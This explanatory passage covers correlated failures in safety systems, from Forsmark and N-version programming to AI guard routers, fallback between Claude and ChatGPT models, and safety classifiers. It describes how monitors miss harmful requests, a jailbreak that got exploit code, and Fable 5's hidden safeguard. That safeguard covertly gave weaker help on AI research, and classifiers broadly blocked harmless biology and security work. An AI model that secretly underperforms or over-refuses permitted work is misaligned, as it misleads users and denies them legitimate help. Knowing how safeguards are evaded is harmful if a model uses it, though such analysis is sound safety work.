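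On 25 July 2006, during maintenance in the switchyard outside the plant, someone opened a live switch and caused a short circuit, according to the European Nuclear Society. Duchac and Noël (2011), in *Disturbances in the European Nuclear Power Plant Safety Related Electrical Systems*, explain that the protective equipment took too long to disconnect the fault, and that the generator's voltage jumped to 118 per cent of normal. The surge knocked out the uninterruptible power supply (UPS) units in trains A and B. All four diesels started, but each one's speed control was powered by the UPS in its own train, so diesels A and B could not supply electricity.

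Faulty low-frequency protection also prevented an automatic transfer to another outside supply, and the control room lost many of its readings. After 22 minutes the operators reconnected outside power by hand. The reactor had enough cooling throughout and released no radioactivity, but it would have had no spare train if a serious accident had happened at the same time.

The UPS units in trains C and D survived, and Duchac and Noël write that nobody knows why. The plant's safety analysis had considered a loss of outside power together with the failure of one train. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Status of OECD/NEA Country Regulatory Responses to the Forsmark-1 Event* (2011) notes that the real event was more serious than that.

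Only the loss of the two UPS units was a common-cause failure in the strict sense. The surge disabled both directly, and each then stopped its own diesel generator, which engineers call a cascading failure. Without the link between UPS and diesel, the surge would not have stopped either generator. Another plant of very similar design had already removed that link, but Forsmark's staff probably did not know. Before the restart, the regulator required Forsmark to make the battery-backed supply more resistant to surges and to secure the power from the diesels, according to the conditions published by the electricity exchange Nord Pool (2006).

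### Do separately written programs fail separately?

One way to avoid a fault like Ariane 5's is to have different people write the software for each unit. In N-version programming, several programs written from one specification run in parallel, and the system uses the majority result. The method would be extremely reliable if the programs failed independently.

Knight and Leveson (1985) tested this in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs for a missile-launch decision, working separately from the same specification. Each program had to pass 200 test inputs. The researchers then ran all of them on a million inputs chosen to resemble real use.

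The programs were individually reliable. Six never failed, and the average failure rate was 0.0007. But several failed on the same input much more often than chance would allow, and the researchers rejected the hypothesis of independent failures at the 99 per cent confidence level. Groups of three programs, decided by a two-out-of-three vote, had an average failure rate of 0.00004. By a rough calculation, that rate would be no more than about 3 × 0.0007², or 0.0000015, if the programs failed independently, so the real rate was more than 20 times as high. Voting still made failures about 17 times rarer than with an average single program.

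The programs could fail together without containing the same mistake, because many faults that looked unrelated and were in different parts of the programs affected the same inputs. A participant with more than ten years of professional experience made mistakes that coincided with those of a student at the other university.

Algirdas Avizienis, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and three former students criticised the experiment. They said that the programming had been casual, the testing inadequate and the problem too small for real diversity, and that a stricter process at their own university, UCLA, had produced very few similar faults. Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, answered that:

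- The students had tested their programs before the 200 inputs, which served only to screen them for the experiment.
- Their programs failed less often than those in the earlier UCLA experiments that had published failure rates.
- The newer UCLA study had counted identical faults but had not tested whether failures coincided. Its 64-page specification also prescribed the algorithms, which left less room for diversity.
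- A NASA-led study of 20 programs from four universities used a method close to UCLA's, and one of the critics took part in it. It also found that failures were not independent.

The NASA result is the strongest of these answers because it does not depend on Knight and Leveson's own methods. But it suggests a weaker effect. The average failure rate was 0.006 for one program and 0.0002 for three, so by the same rough calculation, groups of three failed only about twice as often as independent programs would. How often programs fail together therefore seems to vary a lot, and both studies used small programs, mostly written by students.

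Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that more experiments could not settle the matter for the most critical systems. Showing that software fails less than once in a billion hours takes more than a billion hours of testing, or about 114,000 years on one computer.

### AI models that make the same mistakes

AI developers often use one model to check another, which helps only if the second model catches what the first one misses. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, looked at questions that two models both got wrong and measured how often they chose the same wrong answer:

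| Set of results | Models | Same wrong answer | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| HuggingFace | 349 | 42% | 13% |
| Helm | 71 | 60% | 33% |

In the HuggingFace results, sharing a developer raised agreement by about seven percentage points, and so did sharing a basic architecture. More accurate models agreed more, even when they came from different developers. A model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87 per cent of the questions they both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them. A customer who buys from two companies for diversity may therefore get two nearly identical models.

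These errors also distort the results when one model checks another. Kim and colleagues used one model to mark other models' answers, and it overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from the same developer, because it accepted wrong answers that it would have given too.

For a safeguard that can only allow or block a request, the important question is how often two models are wrong at the same time. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* covers this more directly, with 50 forecasting questions and four families of models. The 2026 paper reports an error correlation of 0.68 between runs of the same model and 0.40 between different models, where 0 means that errors are unrelated and 1 that they always coincide. With correlation ρ, N forecasters are worth about

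N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Ten copies of one model are worth about 1.4, and ten different models with a correlation of 0.40 would be worth about 2.2.

Models may err together because some questions are hard for all of them. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) shows that conclusions about whether models agree "too much" can change drastically with the baseline used for comparison, including how that baseline accounts for question difficulty. A harmful request that two checks both miss gets through whatever the reason, but the reason affects the remedy, because switching to a different model won't help much with a request that is hard for every model.

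### A router and checks built on one base model

Developers often make a guard router and the checks behind it by giving one base model different additional training, and RouteGuard's components share a base model in this way. The effect of shared errors depends on how the parts are connected. Suppose, for illustration, that a router and a check each miss 5 per cent of harmful requests, and that their errors are as correlated as those of the forecasting models:

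| Correlation | Check sees only what the router sends it | Both see every request, and either can block it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.8% missed | 0.25% missed |
| 0.40 (different models) | 7.9% missed | 2.2% missed |
| 0.68 (same model) | 6.5% missed | 3.5% missed |

In the middle column, a harmful request gets through if either part makes a mistake. Shared errors reduce the total slightly, because a request that the router misses would have got past the check anyway. In the last column, a harmful request gets through only if both parts miss it, and a shared base model makes this 14 times as likely as it would be with independent errors.

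Even so, the worst result in the last column is better than the best result in the middle column. A developer who wants the check to back up the router should first run it on every request, and then look for a different base model. Running it on every request takes more computing and produces more false alarms, because either part can block a harmless request. The correlations for safety checks may differ from those for forecasts, especially when errors are rare.

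### Comparing the remedies

Diversity makes shared failures less common but rarely eliminates them, as the student programs and the forecasting models both show. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026), a theoretical paper on models that fail together, finds that rerunning one algorithm on the same data does little to reduce joint errors, and that reducing them takes more data.

A safeguard that works on a different principle is likely to share fewer faults with the others. A fixed rule that stops a coding agent from deleting certain files does not depend on any model's understanding of the request. After Forsmark, an international task group recommended that reactors have some means of powering their cooling systems without electricity, such as steam. But Hauge and colleagues warn that technicians get less practice with each type of device when a plant has many types, which can lead to maintenance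 mistakes.

Physical separation protects against local causes such as fire, flooding or sea spray. It would not have saved Ariane 5, because its two units would have failed wherever they were. At Forsmark the surge travelled through the electrical connections, so distance alone would not have stopped it. Running copies of an AI check in two data centres protects against a power cut, but a request that gets past one copy will probably get past the other.

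The most direct remedy for switching-layer failures is a safeguard that the layer cannot turn off, such as the Therac-20's independent circuits. In the invented example, the switching layer could not turn off one of the three safeguards, and harm followed about once in 91,000 demands. If the switching errors, which occurred once in 1,000 demands, had turned off all three, harm would have followed about once in 1,000 demands, however good the safeguards were.

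Such a safeguard needs its own sensors and power, or a shared cause can disable it along with the others. It must also be safe to leave on in every mode, which rules out a passenger air bag. A pressure relief valve, which opens by itself when pressure gets too high, is a better candidate. But Hauge and colleagues put β for these valves at 11 per cent, so a plant with several of them can't treat them as independent.

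## Guard routers: trained classifiers that choose the safeguards

AI services use guard routers mainly to save money and time, but also because several specialist safety checks may be more accurate than one general check. A service that ran every check on every request would not need a router, so no routing error could turn a check off.

### Why services route requests

Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, estimate that checking everything with a second language model could double the cost of a service if the second model is about as capable as the first. They first use a probe, a small classifier that uses numbers the main model has already computed. The probe allows requests with low scores, flags those with high scores, and sends the uncertain ones in between to a language model. In their tests on cyberattack requests, this combination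 made slightly fewer errors than the language model alone, at about a fiftieth of the cost, though the margins of error were wide.

According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the company's first Constitutional Classifiers increased the computing its models needed by 23.7 per cent. The new design, in which a probe screens all traffic and passes suspicious exchanges to a stronger check, adds only about 1 per cent.

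OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes a similar arrangement for topics such as biology and self-harm. Small, fast classifiers pick out the relevant content, and a slower model called Safety Reasoner reviews it. Even so, safety reasoning has used up to 16 per cent of all computing in some launches. To avoid delays, OpenAI sometimes runs Safety Reasoner in the background while the user receives the answer, and intervenes if the model finds a problem.

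The argument for specialists is that different harms need different rules. An AI agent that deletes a user's emails without permission breaks a rule about agents, though its words may be harmless and it hasn't carried out a cyberattack. Mo and colleagues argue that a single guard model trained on all such rules tends to blur the differences between them.

### How RouteGuard works

RouteGuard, the system that Mo and colleagues built, has one router and five specialists. The specialists cover agent safety, cybersecurity, physical harm, non-violent misconduct and social risks such as hate speech. Each conversation goes through these steps:

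1. The router reads the conversation and lists the domains in which it sees a threat.
2. The system runs the specialists for those domains.
3. Each specialist names the violations it finds in its own domain, or answers "none".
4. The system joins the findings. One violation from any specialist makes the conversation unsafe.
5. If the router's list is empty, the system takes the null route and labels the conversation safe without running a specialist.

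In one test case, an AI assistant looks up a doctor's appointment in a user's calendar. The entry contains an instruction to give another person permanent access to the user's smart lock, and the assistant obeys. The correct labels belong to three domains: agent safety, cybersecurity and non-violent misconduct. If the router lists only agent safety, the system can still label the case unsafe, but it will miss the other two labels.

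The router does more damage if it lists only a wrong domain, such as physical harm. Each specialist is trained to answer "none" when the harm belongs to another domain, so the system would probably label the case safe, as it certainly would on the null route.

### Why a miss on the null route is final

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the router sends 4 per cent of harmful requests down the null route, and the specialists miss 5 per cent of the rest. The total missed is

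4% + 96% × 5% = 8.8%.

Perfect specialists would reduce this only to 4 per cent. In general, if the router skips a share r of harmful requests and the specialists miss a share s of those they see, the system misses

r + (1 − r)s,

which can never be less than r.

The null route saves little computation in the largest version of RouteGuard. The router that decides whether to run the specialists has 8 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a model, while the five specialists have 0.6 billion each, or 3 billion in total. Computation rises roughly with size, so running every specialist on every request would add less than 40 per cent to the computation the router already uses.

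It would also produce more false alarms. If each specialist wrongly flags 1 per cent of harmless requests, and their errors are independent, the five together flag 4.9 per cent. The null route protects harmless requests from these errors, so a developer must weigh that benefit against the misses.

Systems with a lightweight first stage also have a null route, even if their designers don't call it that, because requests that a probe scores low never reach a stronger check. Kramár and colleagues found that probes can miss many more harmful requests on unfamiliar kinds of input. One probe, trained mainly on short inputs, missed about 10 per cent of short harmful requests but 88 per cent of those placed in very long inputs. Training the same type of probe on long inputs reduced the misses there to 1.3 per cent, but made training 22 times as expensive. A new design missed 3 per cent without that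 extra training. People can also deliberately write inputs that cause a router to make the wrong choice.

A system can correct some routing errors by revisiting its choice later. *RADE* (Abbas, Hassani and Awad, 2026) recommends letting the system call a stronger check after drafting an answer, for example when the evidence turns out to conflict. This requires spare computing capacity, and the paper warns that overload may lead the system to turn a check off. It also argues that a router is itself a safety policy and should account for how bad a mistake would be, as well as how likely. A badly rewritten meeting note wastes a minute of a user's time, whereas an unauthorised action on a customer's account may be impossible to undo.

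### When almost every request is harmless

Dangerous requests are rare in ordinary use, which makes false alarms a bigger problem than a router's error rates suggest. Suppose that 1 request in 10,000 is dangerous, and that a router flags 99 per cent of the dangerous requests and 1 per cent of the rest. A second check then catches 95 per cent of the dangerous requests it sees and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the harmless ones. These invented rates give the following numbers for a million requests:

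| | Dangerous | Harmless | Share that is dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| All requests | 100 | 999,900 | 0.01% |
| Flagged by the router | 99 | 9,999 | 1% |
| Also flagged by the second check | 94 | 100 | 48% |

Only about 1 per cent of the requests the router flags are dangerous. Catching the one dangerous request it missed would hardly change this. For half of the flagged requests to be dangerous, the router could flag only about 1 in 10,000 harmless requests.

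A service that refused every flagged request would therefore refuse about 100 harmless requests for each dangerous one. Partly for this reason, Anthropic passes flagged exchanges to a stronger classifier. The first stage can then flag more readily, since a false alarm there uses some computing but does not by itself cause a refusal. In a month of real use, the whole system refused 0.05 per cent of harmless requests. If 1 request in 10,000 were dangerous, the system would still refuse about five harmless requests for each dangerous one it received.

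The table assumes independent errors. If the two models share some, both will flag more than 100 harmless requests.

Developers have to decide how many false alarms they will accept to prevent one miss. When Kramár and colleagues set their thresholds, they weighted the false alarm rate on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as the miss rate. Even with this weighting, a single miss can count far more than a single false alarm, because dangerous requests are rare. If 1 request in 10,000 is dangerous, one miss changes the miss rate about 10,000 times as much as one false alarm changes the false alarm rate, so one miss counts as much as about 1,000 false alarms.

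### How well RouteGuard performed

Mo and colleagues tested RouteGuard on GuardZoo, a benchmark of 32,460 samples that they built from nine existing datasets. Three AI models labelled each sample, and people settled the 12,327 cases in which the models disagreed. About half of the samples are unsafe. The researchers trained RouteGuard on part of the data from seven of the datasets, then tested it on the rest of that data and on all of the other two datasets.

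Their main measure of whether a system detects unsafe content is the F1 score, which combines misses and false alarms:

F1 = 2C / (2C + F + M),

where C is the number of unsafe samples the system catches, F the number of false alarms and M the number of misses. A perfect system scores 100 per cent. The table compares RouteGuard with single guard models that had the same training data:

| System | F1, familiar sources | F1, held-out sources |
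|---|---|---|
| RouteGuard, largest version | 91.48 | 66.33 |
| Qwen3Guard-4B | 91.38 | 46.43 |
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.26 | 36.94 |
| ShieldGemma-9B | 90.88 | 65.64 |
| LlamaGuard3-8B | 90.46 | 66.11 |

RouteGuard came first in both columns, but the best single guard was within about 0.2 points each time.

F1 depends partly on how common unsafe samples are, so the fall from 91.48 to 66.33 may not mean that RouteGuard copes badly with new material. By a rough calculation from the published scores and sample counts, about 59 per cent of the samples from familiar sources were unsafe, compared with 13 to 22 per cent of the held-out ones. RouteGuard's scores on familiar sources imply that it caught about 97 per cent of unsafe samples and wrongly flagged about 23 per cent of safe ones, which gives an F1 of 91. With the same error rates, its F1 would be 67 if only 20 per cent of the samples were unsafe.

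The problem is easier to see in RouteGuard's score for naming the type of harm, which Mo and colleagues measured only on unsafe samples. That score fell from 72 to 53 on the held-out sources. The best single guard scored 46 there, so RouteGuard's advantage is clearer in naming harms than in detecting them.

The choice of router made a large difference. With the same five specialists, a router that copied the choices made for the most similar training conversations had an F1 of only 71 on familiar sources, while three other simple routers scored between 80 and 82. The benefit of specialisation varied by domain. The specialist scored 94 at naming agent-safety violations, compared with 81 for a single guard of the same size, but the single guard was slightly better at naming non-violent misconduct.

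Specialists also make the system easier to extend. When a new type of threat appears, a developer can train one new specialist, leave the others unchanged and update the router on a sample of data from every domain. Single guards that learned one domain after another became worse at naming harms. However, updating the router for a new specialist could affect which requests reach the old ones.

### SafeRoute: a larger guard for hard cases

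*SafeRoute* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025) combines a small guard model with one about eight times its size, and a router decides which of the two should judge each request. Every request gets at least one check, so SafeRoute has no null route in RouteGuard's sense. If the router wrongly sends a hard case to the small guard, that guard may still judge it correctly.

To train the router, Lee and colleagues ran both guards on labelled examples. They marked an example as hard only if the small guard was wrong and the large one was right. In one hard example, a user asks how to hide a body in the video game *Hitman*. The small guard classified the exchange as harmful, while the large one correctly classified it as safe. The router learns to predict such cases from the small guard's internal numbers, so it adds little computation.

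A simpler method is to use the large guard whenever the small one has low confidence. But a small guard can be wrong with high confidence, which *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025) also lists among the failure modes of multi-stage guards. The small guard can also have low confidence in cases that the large guard gets wrong, and sending those on only wastes time. SafeRoute still makes many routing errors, but its F1 for identifying hard cases averaged 50 per cent over six benchmarks, compared with 35 per cent for the simpler method.

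SafeRoute sent about 20 per cent of cases to the large guard. On ToxicChat, a benchmark of 5,083 user prompts, it took 75 seconds, compared with 33 for the small guard alone and 149 for the large one. Its average F1 for detecting harm was 75.5 per cent, about the same as the large guard's and well above the small guard's 67.2.

These averages hide a difference that matters for safety. Lee and colleagues tried two large guards, Llama Guard and Granite Guardian, with these results on one set of 1,699 prompts:

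| Guard | Harmful prompts missed | Flagged prompts that were harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Small guard alone | 31% | 18% |
| Large Llama Guard alone | 35% | 7% |
| SafeRoute with Llama Guard | 32% | 7% |
| Granite Guardian alone | 8% | 24% |
| SafeRoute with Granite Guardian | 13% | 15% |

With Llama Guard, SafeRoute mostly removed false alarms and missed slightly more harmful prompts than the small guard alone. With Granite Guardian, it prevented more than half of the small guard's misses. A service that adds a router to catch more harmful prompts therefore needs a large guard that misses fewer of them than the small guard does, which a higher F1 score alone does not guarantee.

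On another test set, the small guard had an F1 of 67, the large Llama Guard 71 and SafeRoute 73. A router that always chose the right guard would have scored 81 and used the large guard's verdict in only 5 per cent of cases. When Lee and colleagues gave their router information from the large guard, the router became more accurate, but the system became slower than using the large guard for everything.

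Lee and colleagues also had to correct a mistake in their original experiments. About 70 per cent of the main training examples contained only a user's prompt. Their program added the word "None" as a reply to each of these, and the small guard judged this reply instead of the prompt. The router therefore learned from inputs unlike those it later received, and nobody noticed until an outside user reported the problem. Lee and colleagues then repeated all the experiments, and their main conclusions held.

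### Does routing between models reduce harm?

Some routers choose which model answers a request, instead of which model checks it. If different models are safe on different requests, a good router could produce less harm than any single model. *False Floors* (Bhatti and Vaddina, 2026) examines how researchers test this and finds that the result depends heavily on the baseline.

The usual baseline is the best single model, but researchers have to decide how to identify it. In this invented example, a company has two models, and the table gives the share of requests that each answers harmfully:

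| | Earlier requests | New requests |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 10% | 20% |
| Model B | 12% | 15% |
| Router | | 17% |

A company choosing one model in advance would pick A, and compared with A, the router would reduce harm from 20 to 17 per cent. A researcher choosing after seeing the results for the new requests would pick B and conclude that the router increases harm. Nobody could have made that choice before the new requests arrived, because it depends on the test labels, which mark the harmful answers. The router had to work without those labels, so a fair baseline must be chosen without them too.

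Bhatti and Vaddina measured the effect with published results for 44 models on 393 harmful requests. They left out whole categories of request, chose the baseline and trained the router on the others, and then tested both on the missing categories. The table gives the average share of harmful answers for groups of different sizes:

| Models to choose from | Best model chosen with the test labels | Best model chosen without them | Router |
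|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 18.7% | 23.0% | 22.3% |
| 3 | 12.8% | 19.5% | 18.1% |
| 5 | 6.5% | 16.2% | 13.9% |
| 44 | 0% | 11.3% | 8.2% |

The router does worse than the first baseline in every row and better than the second. With 44 models, it could not have beaten the first, because in each part of the test at least one model gave no harmful answers. The gap between the two baselines grows with the size of the group, because a larger group offers more models to choose from in hindsight.

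The gap was much smaller when new requests resembled earlier ones. With requests divided at random, choosing the baseline with the test labels made it look better by only 0.3 to 3.0 percentage points. With whole categories held out, the figure was 4.5 to 11.3 points in the same experiment. (The table comes from a separate run, so its smallest gap is slightly different.)

The router's average lead over the fair baseline came almost entirely from sometimes picking a better single model for all the requests, rather than from matching different requests to different models. Picking a better single model accounted for 98 per cent of the gain with two models and all of it with larger groups. In 82 to 91 per cent of the cases tested, each a group of models with one held-out part of the data, the router sent every request to the same model as the baseline, so the median difference in harm was zero.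 When Bhatti and Vaddina instead divided the requests at random, the router usually used more than one model and beat even the baseline chosen with hindsight. Routing between models can therefore reduce harm on familiar kinds of request, but this experiment gives little reason to expect much benefit on new ones.

The size of the effect varies a lot. Only three of seven safety datasets met Bhatti and Vaddina's preset test for a larger gap, and the gap was large in only one, the dataset in the table. Much of that gap came from copyright requests. Without them, the extra penalty from holding out categories with two models fell from 4.1 to 1.1 points. Two AI judges labelled the answers, and using only one particular judge's labels reduced the 11.3-point gap to 1.2 points.

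A comparison of models also needs to include refusals of harmless requests. The model with the least harm in the group of 44 refused such requests 1.62 times as often as the typical model. A router or a company that considered only harmful answers would favour such a model without accounting for the effect on ordinary users.

The same problem with baselines affects the comparison between RouteGuard and single guards. LlamaGuard3-8B came within 0.22 points of RouteGuard on held-out sources, but a developer using only the results on familiar sources would have chosen Qwen3Guard-4B, the best single guard there. It scored 46.43 on held-out sources, almost 20 points below RouteGuard. The single guards' scores on familiar sources were so close that the developer could easily have picked a different one. RouteGuard's practical advantage may therefore be that it spares developers a risky choice,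 though two held-out datasets are too few to establish this.

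## Fallback between models in Claude and ChatGPT

For safety reasons, Anthropic and OpenAI both send some chatbot requests to a different model from the one the user chose. Claude's Fable models pass flagged requests to a less capable model, which would be less useful to an attacker. OpenAI, by contrast, began testing a router in September 2025 that sent emotional conversations in ChatGPT to models it considered better at handling them.

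### How Claude changes models

When a classifier flags a request to Fable 5, 5.1 or 5.2, the topic determines what happens next, according to Anthropic:

| Topic | Examples | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive cybersecurity | Writing malware, or exploits (code that attacks a software flaw) | Opus 4.8 answers |
| Biology and chemistry that could help or harm people | Virology, toxicology, drug design | Opus 5 answers |
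| Development of the most advanced AI models | Systems for training a model on many computers, chip design | Opus 5 answers |
| Attempts to extract the model's reasoning | Trying to make it reveal its summarised thinking | No model answers |

The last rule is a defence against distillation, in which a competitor trains its own model on Claude's output.

The classifiers examine everything the model reads, including files, web search results and its memory. If someone asks for a summary of a web page, text on that page can therefore trigger a fallback.

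After Claude's apps switch a conversation to an Opus model, that model answers for the rest of the conversation unless the user selects Fable again. The flagged text is still in the conversation after the user switches back, so it can trigger the classifiers again. Anthropic suggests editing the earlier message before retrying. Users can also turn off automatic switching, in which case a flagged request pauses the conversation.

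Latching makes each false alarm affect more messages. Suppose, for illustration, that the classifiers wrongly flag 1 in 200 harmless messages, independently of one another, and that a conversation has 20 messages. If each switch lasted for one message, the weaker model would answer 0.1 messages per conversation on average. With a latched switch that the user never resets, it would answer about one. The latch adds little protection, since an attacker can switch back at any time. It mainly prevents Fable from processing the same flagged text on every turn.

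The Opus models have their own classifiers. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* explains that Opus 5 hands offensive cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8. A conversation that moved from Fable to Opus 5 because of a question about viruses can therefore move again, to Opus 4.8, because of a question about malware. If Opus 4.8 also blocks the request, the user gets no answer.

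Developers who connect their own software to Claude through its programming interface (API) have to set up the fallback themselves. Otherwise they get a refusal, which the API returns with the code that normally means success. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* warns that a monitoring system that looks only for errors will never see it. Even with fallback configured, there are gaps:

- If the Opus model is overloaded or has reached its usage limit, the API returns the refusal instead. Fallback can therefore stop working when many requests need it at once.
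- When an agent calls other models while using a tool, those calls do not inherit the setting.
- After a fallback, the API sends later requests in that conversation straight to the same model for about an hour. It does not guarantee this, so the original model may run again at any time.

The first two gaps cost the user an answer but do not let a dangerous request through, because the classifier has already stopped Fable.

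A classifier can also stop Fable partway through an answer. If the user is receiving the answer as Fable writes it, Opus continues from the visible text without the reasoning behind it, and the user keeps what they have already read. If the API is holding the answer until it is complete, it discards the unfinished text and Opus starts again, which avoids joining two models' work.

### ChatGPT's routing by message

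On 2 September 2025, OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* announced that ChatGPT would soon send conversations with signs of acute distress to a reasoning model, whichever model the person had chosen. Reasoning models take longer to answer, but in OpenAI's tests they followed safety guidelines more consistently and were harder to manipulate.

By the end of the month OpenAI was testing the router on "sensitive and emotional topics" more generally. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said in a statement reproduced by Willison (2025) that the router decided separately for each message and that any switch was temporary. A false alarm would therefore affect only one reply. But a distressed person's next message may sound neutral, and the router could return them to the ordinary model if it gave too little weight to earlier messages. In May 2026, OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT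 better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) announced updates for risks that emerge gradually.

Claude's apps display a notice after each switch. ChatGPT named the active model only when the user asked, which could cause mode confusion. Paying subscribers complained that they could not turn the routing off or easily tell when it happened, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers*.

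OpenAI also changed the destination in October 2025. It said that sensitive conversations would go to GPT-5 Instant, a faster model, if the user had selected a non-reasoning model or the automatic setting, so that people would get a helpful response more quickly. The best fallback for someone in distress evidently depends on how quickly the model responds as well as how closely it follows the rules.

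### The launch of Fable 5 and its hidden safeguard

When Anthropic launched Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, Opus 4.8 handled all the fallbacks, including those for suspected distillation. Anthropic reported that the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions on average. Some commentators treated this as a false alarm rate, but it counts justified fallbacks as well as mistakes. It is also an average over all users, so the rate for a biologist or a security engineer could be quite different.

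Fable 5 also had a safeguard that users could not see. According to the original system card, Anthropic's report on its safety tests, the model would give less effective help with developing the most advanced AI. Instead of switching to another model, the system could alter the user's prompt, adjust the model's internal calculations or apply a small amount of extra training. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) quotes Anthropic's estimate that this would affect about 0.03 per cent of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1 per cent of organisations. This figure is a share of traffic, so it cannot be compared directly with the 5 per cent of sessions.

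Anthropic introduced the restriction to avoid helping other developers build equally dangerous models faster, perhaps without equally strong safeguards. In a statement quoted by Willison (2026) in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, the company said it hid the restriction because people can probe a visible safeguard, so making one robust enough takes time. It said a hidden safeguard could be narrower, with very few false positives, and ready sooner.

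Researchers objected within hours. In *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, Goldman (2026) quotes Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, calling the covert limits "appalling". Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, called the policy "secret sabotage" and said it strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety to justify monopoly. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI argued that Anthropic was still using its best model for its own AI research, so the restriction would increase the imbalance of power without stopping progress.

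Anthropic apologised the next day, said it had made "the wrong tradeoff" and promised to make the safeguard visible. Flagged requests would now go to Opus 4.8 with a notice. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) records the change in a revision dated 11 June. The change addressed the complaint about secrecy but not Howard's, and Willison would have preferred Anthropic to drop the restriction entirely.

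The company's point about probing is sound, because an attacker can use a notice to tell whether a new wording has worked. But legitimate users can also use it to tell when the classifier has made a mistake. Without a notice, they would probably blame the model or their own code and have no reason to report a false alarm. Outsiders could therefore hardly have checked whether false positives really were rare. A hidden restriction can also do more damage than a fallback, because users who don't know that Fable's answer was deliberately weakened may rely on it instead of looking elsewhere.

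Fable 5 was available for three days before the US government imposed export controls on it. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that researchers at Amazon had found a way past the safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic could not check users' nationalities quickly enough to comply, so it suspended access for everyone.

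The company found that less capable models, including Opus 4.8, could identify the same flaws, which suggests that this miss gave attackers little they could not get elsewhere. It nevertheless trained a new classifier and restored access on 1 July. The classifier blocks the technique in over 99 per cent of cases, but it also flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

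### Anthropic's case for starting too broad

Anthropic deliberately blocks some requests that are probably harmless, and calls this a safety margin. It made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model, and at first it blocked almost all biology requests.

Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) defends this choice. Harmful and beneficial biology can look alike. For example, researchers developed the blood-pressure drug captopril from toxic components of snake venom, and making a live vaccine means growing the pathogen it protects against. A single harmful request that the classifier misses could contribute to a catastrophe. The alternative was to delay the release of the whole model for weeks or months while researchers refined the classifier.

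Most biologists lost little compared with that delay. Their questions went to Opus 4.8, which they would have used anyway if Anthropic had not released Fable 5, and everyone else got the new model sooner. The argument is weaker for people who chose Fable for a long coding task and were switched away from it halfway through because of an unrelated word in a file. It does not support the hidden safeguard at all, because the users it affected did not get Opus's best answer.

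Legitimate users made many complaints about false alarms. The immunologist Derya Unutmaz wrote that the word "cancer" alone triggered the biology safeguard, according to The Executive Brief's *Claude Fable 5 blocks “Hello” in under 5% of sessions, Anthropic admits*. A security specialist quoted by SecurityBrief said that terms central to routine defensive work, such as CVEs (the standard labels for known software flaws), frequently caused a fallback. Andrej Karpathy, who had recently joined Anthropic, described the safeguards as "a little too trigger-happy for launch". These reports don't show how often false alarms occurred, but they fit Anthropic's account of a deliberately broad classifier.

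Cybersecurity requests are hard to classify partly because the same words can have opposite purposes. OpenAI gives the example of a request to find vulnerabilities in "my code", which may come from the owner or from someone planning an attack. A better classifier cannot fully solve this if the request contains no evidence of who is asking. Both companies therefore also run programmes that give vetted users fewer restrictions.

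On 7 August 2026 Anthropic announced a retrained biology classifier. The company had rewritten the rules that define harmful and harmless requests, consulted internal and external experts, and produced new training data from the revised rules. In Anthropic's tests, biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85 per cent. Fable should now usually handle questions about symptoms, laboratory results and school biology, but professional research in areas such as virology still goes to Opus.

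The announcement gives no miss rate for either the old classifier or the new one. It says only that Anthropic verified that the new one would "still generally trigger" for harmful requests and for research that could have harmful uses. The 85 per cent figure cannot fill this gap, because dangerous requests are such a small part of the total. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the old classifier caused 10,000 biology fallbacks, ten of them for dangerous requests:

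| | Dangerous requests caught | Total fallbacks | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old classifier | 10 | 10,000 | |
| New classifier, no added misses | 10 | 1,500 | 85% |
| New classifier, half the dangerous requests missed | 5 | 1,495 | 85% |

The published result would be the same in the last two rows, although one classifier would be far more dangerous than the other.

Anthropic has published more about misses in cybersecurity. At launch, an outside partner found that Fable 5 complied with none of its harmful single-message requests, even when the partner used 30 public techniques for bypassing safeguards. Participants in a bug bounty, which pays people for finding flaws, spent more than 1,000 hours testing and found no universal jailbreak, a method that unlocks a wide range of harmful behaviour. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) made some progress towards one in a brief test. These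 results are reassuring about simple attacks, but they do not cover the biology classifier that Anthropic retrained in August.

With Fable 5.1, Anthropic also reduced cybersecurity interventions in its coding agent by an average of about 60 per cent per session. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* attributes part of this reduction to a policy change that lets the model look for software vulnerabilities, though not write exploits for them. The reduction therefore reflects both better classification and a narrower definition of what to block. It also addressed a commercial problem. In Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026), Joseph Perla, who founded a company that routes requests between models, said the company's users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interventions.

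### What a benchmark score measures

A benchmark normally tests one model, but a test of Fable may include answers from Opus. Testers can leave fallback on and score the answer from whichever model responds, or turn it off and count each refusal as a failure. This choice can affect the score more than any difference between competing models.

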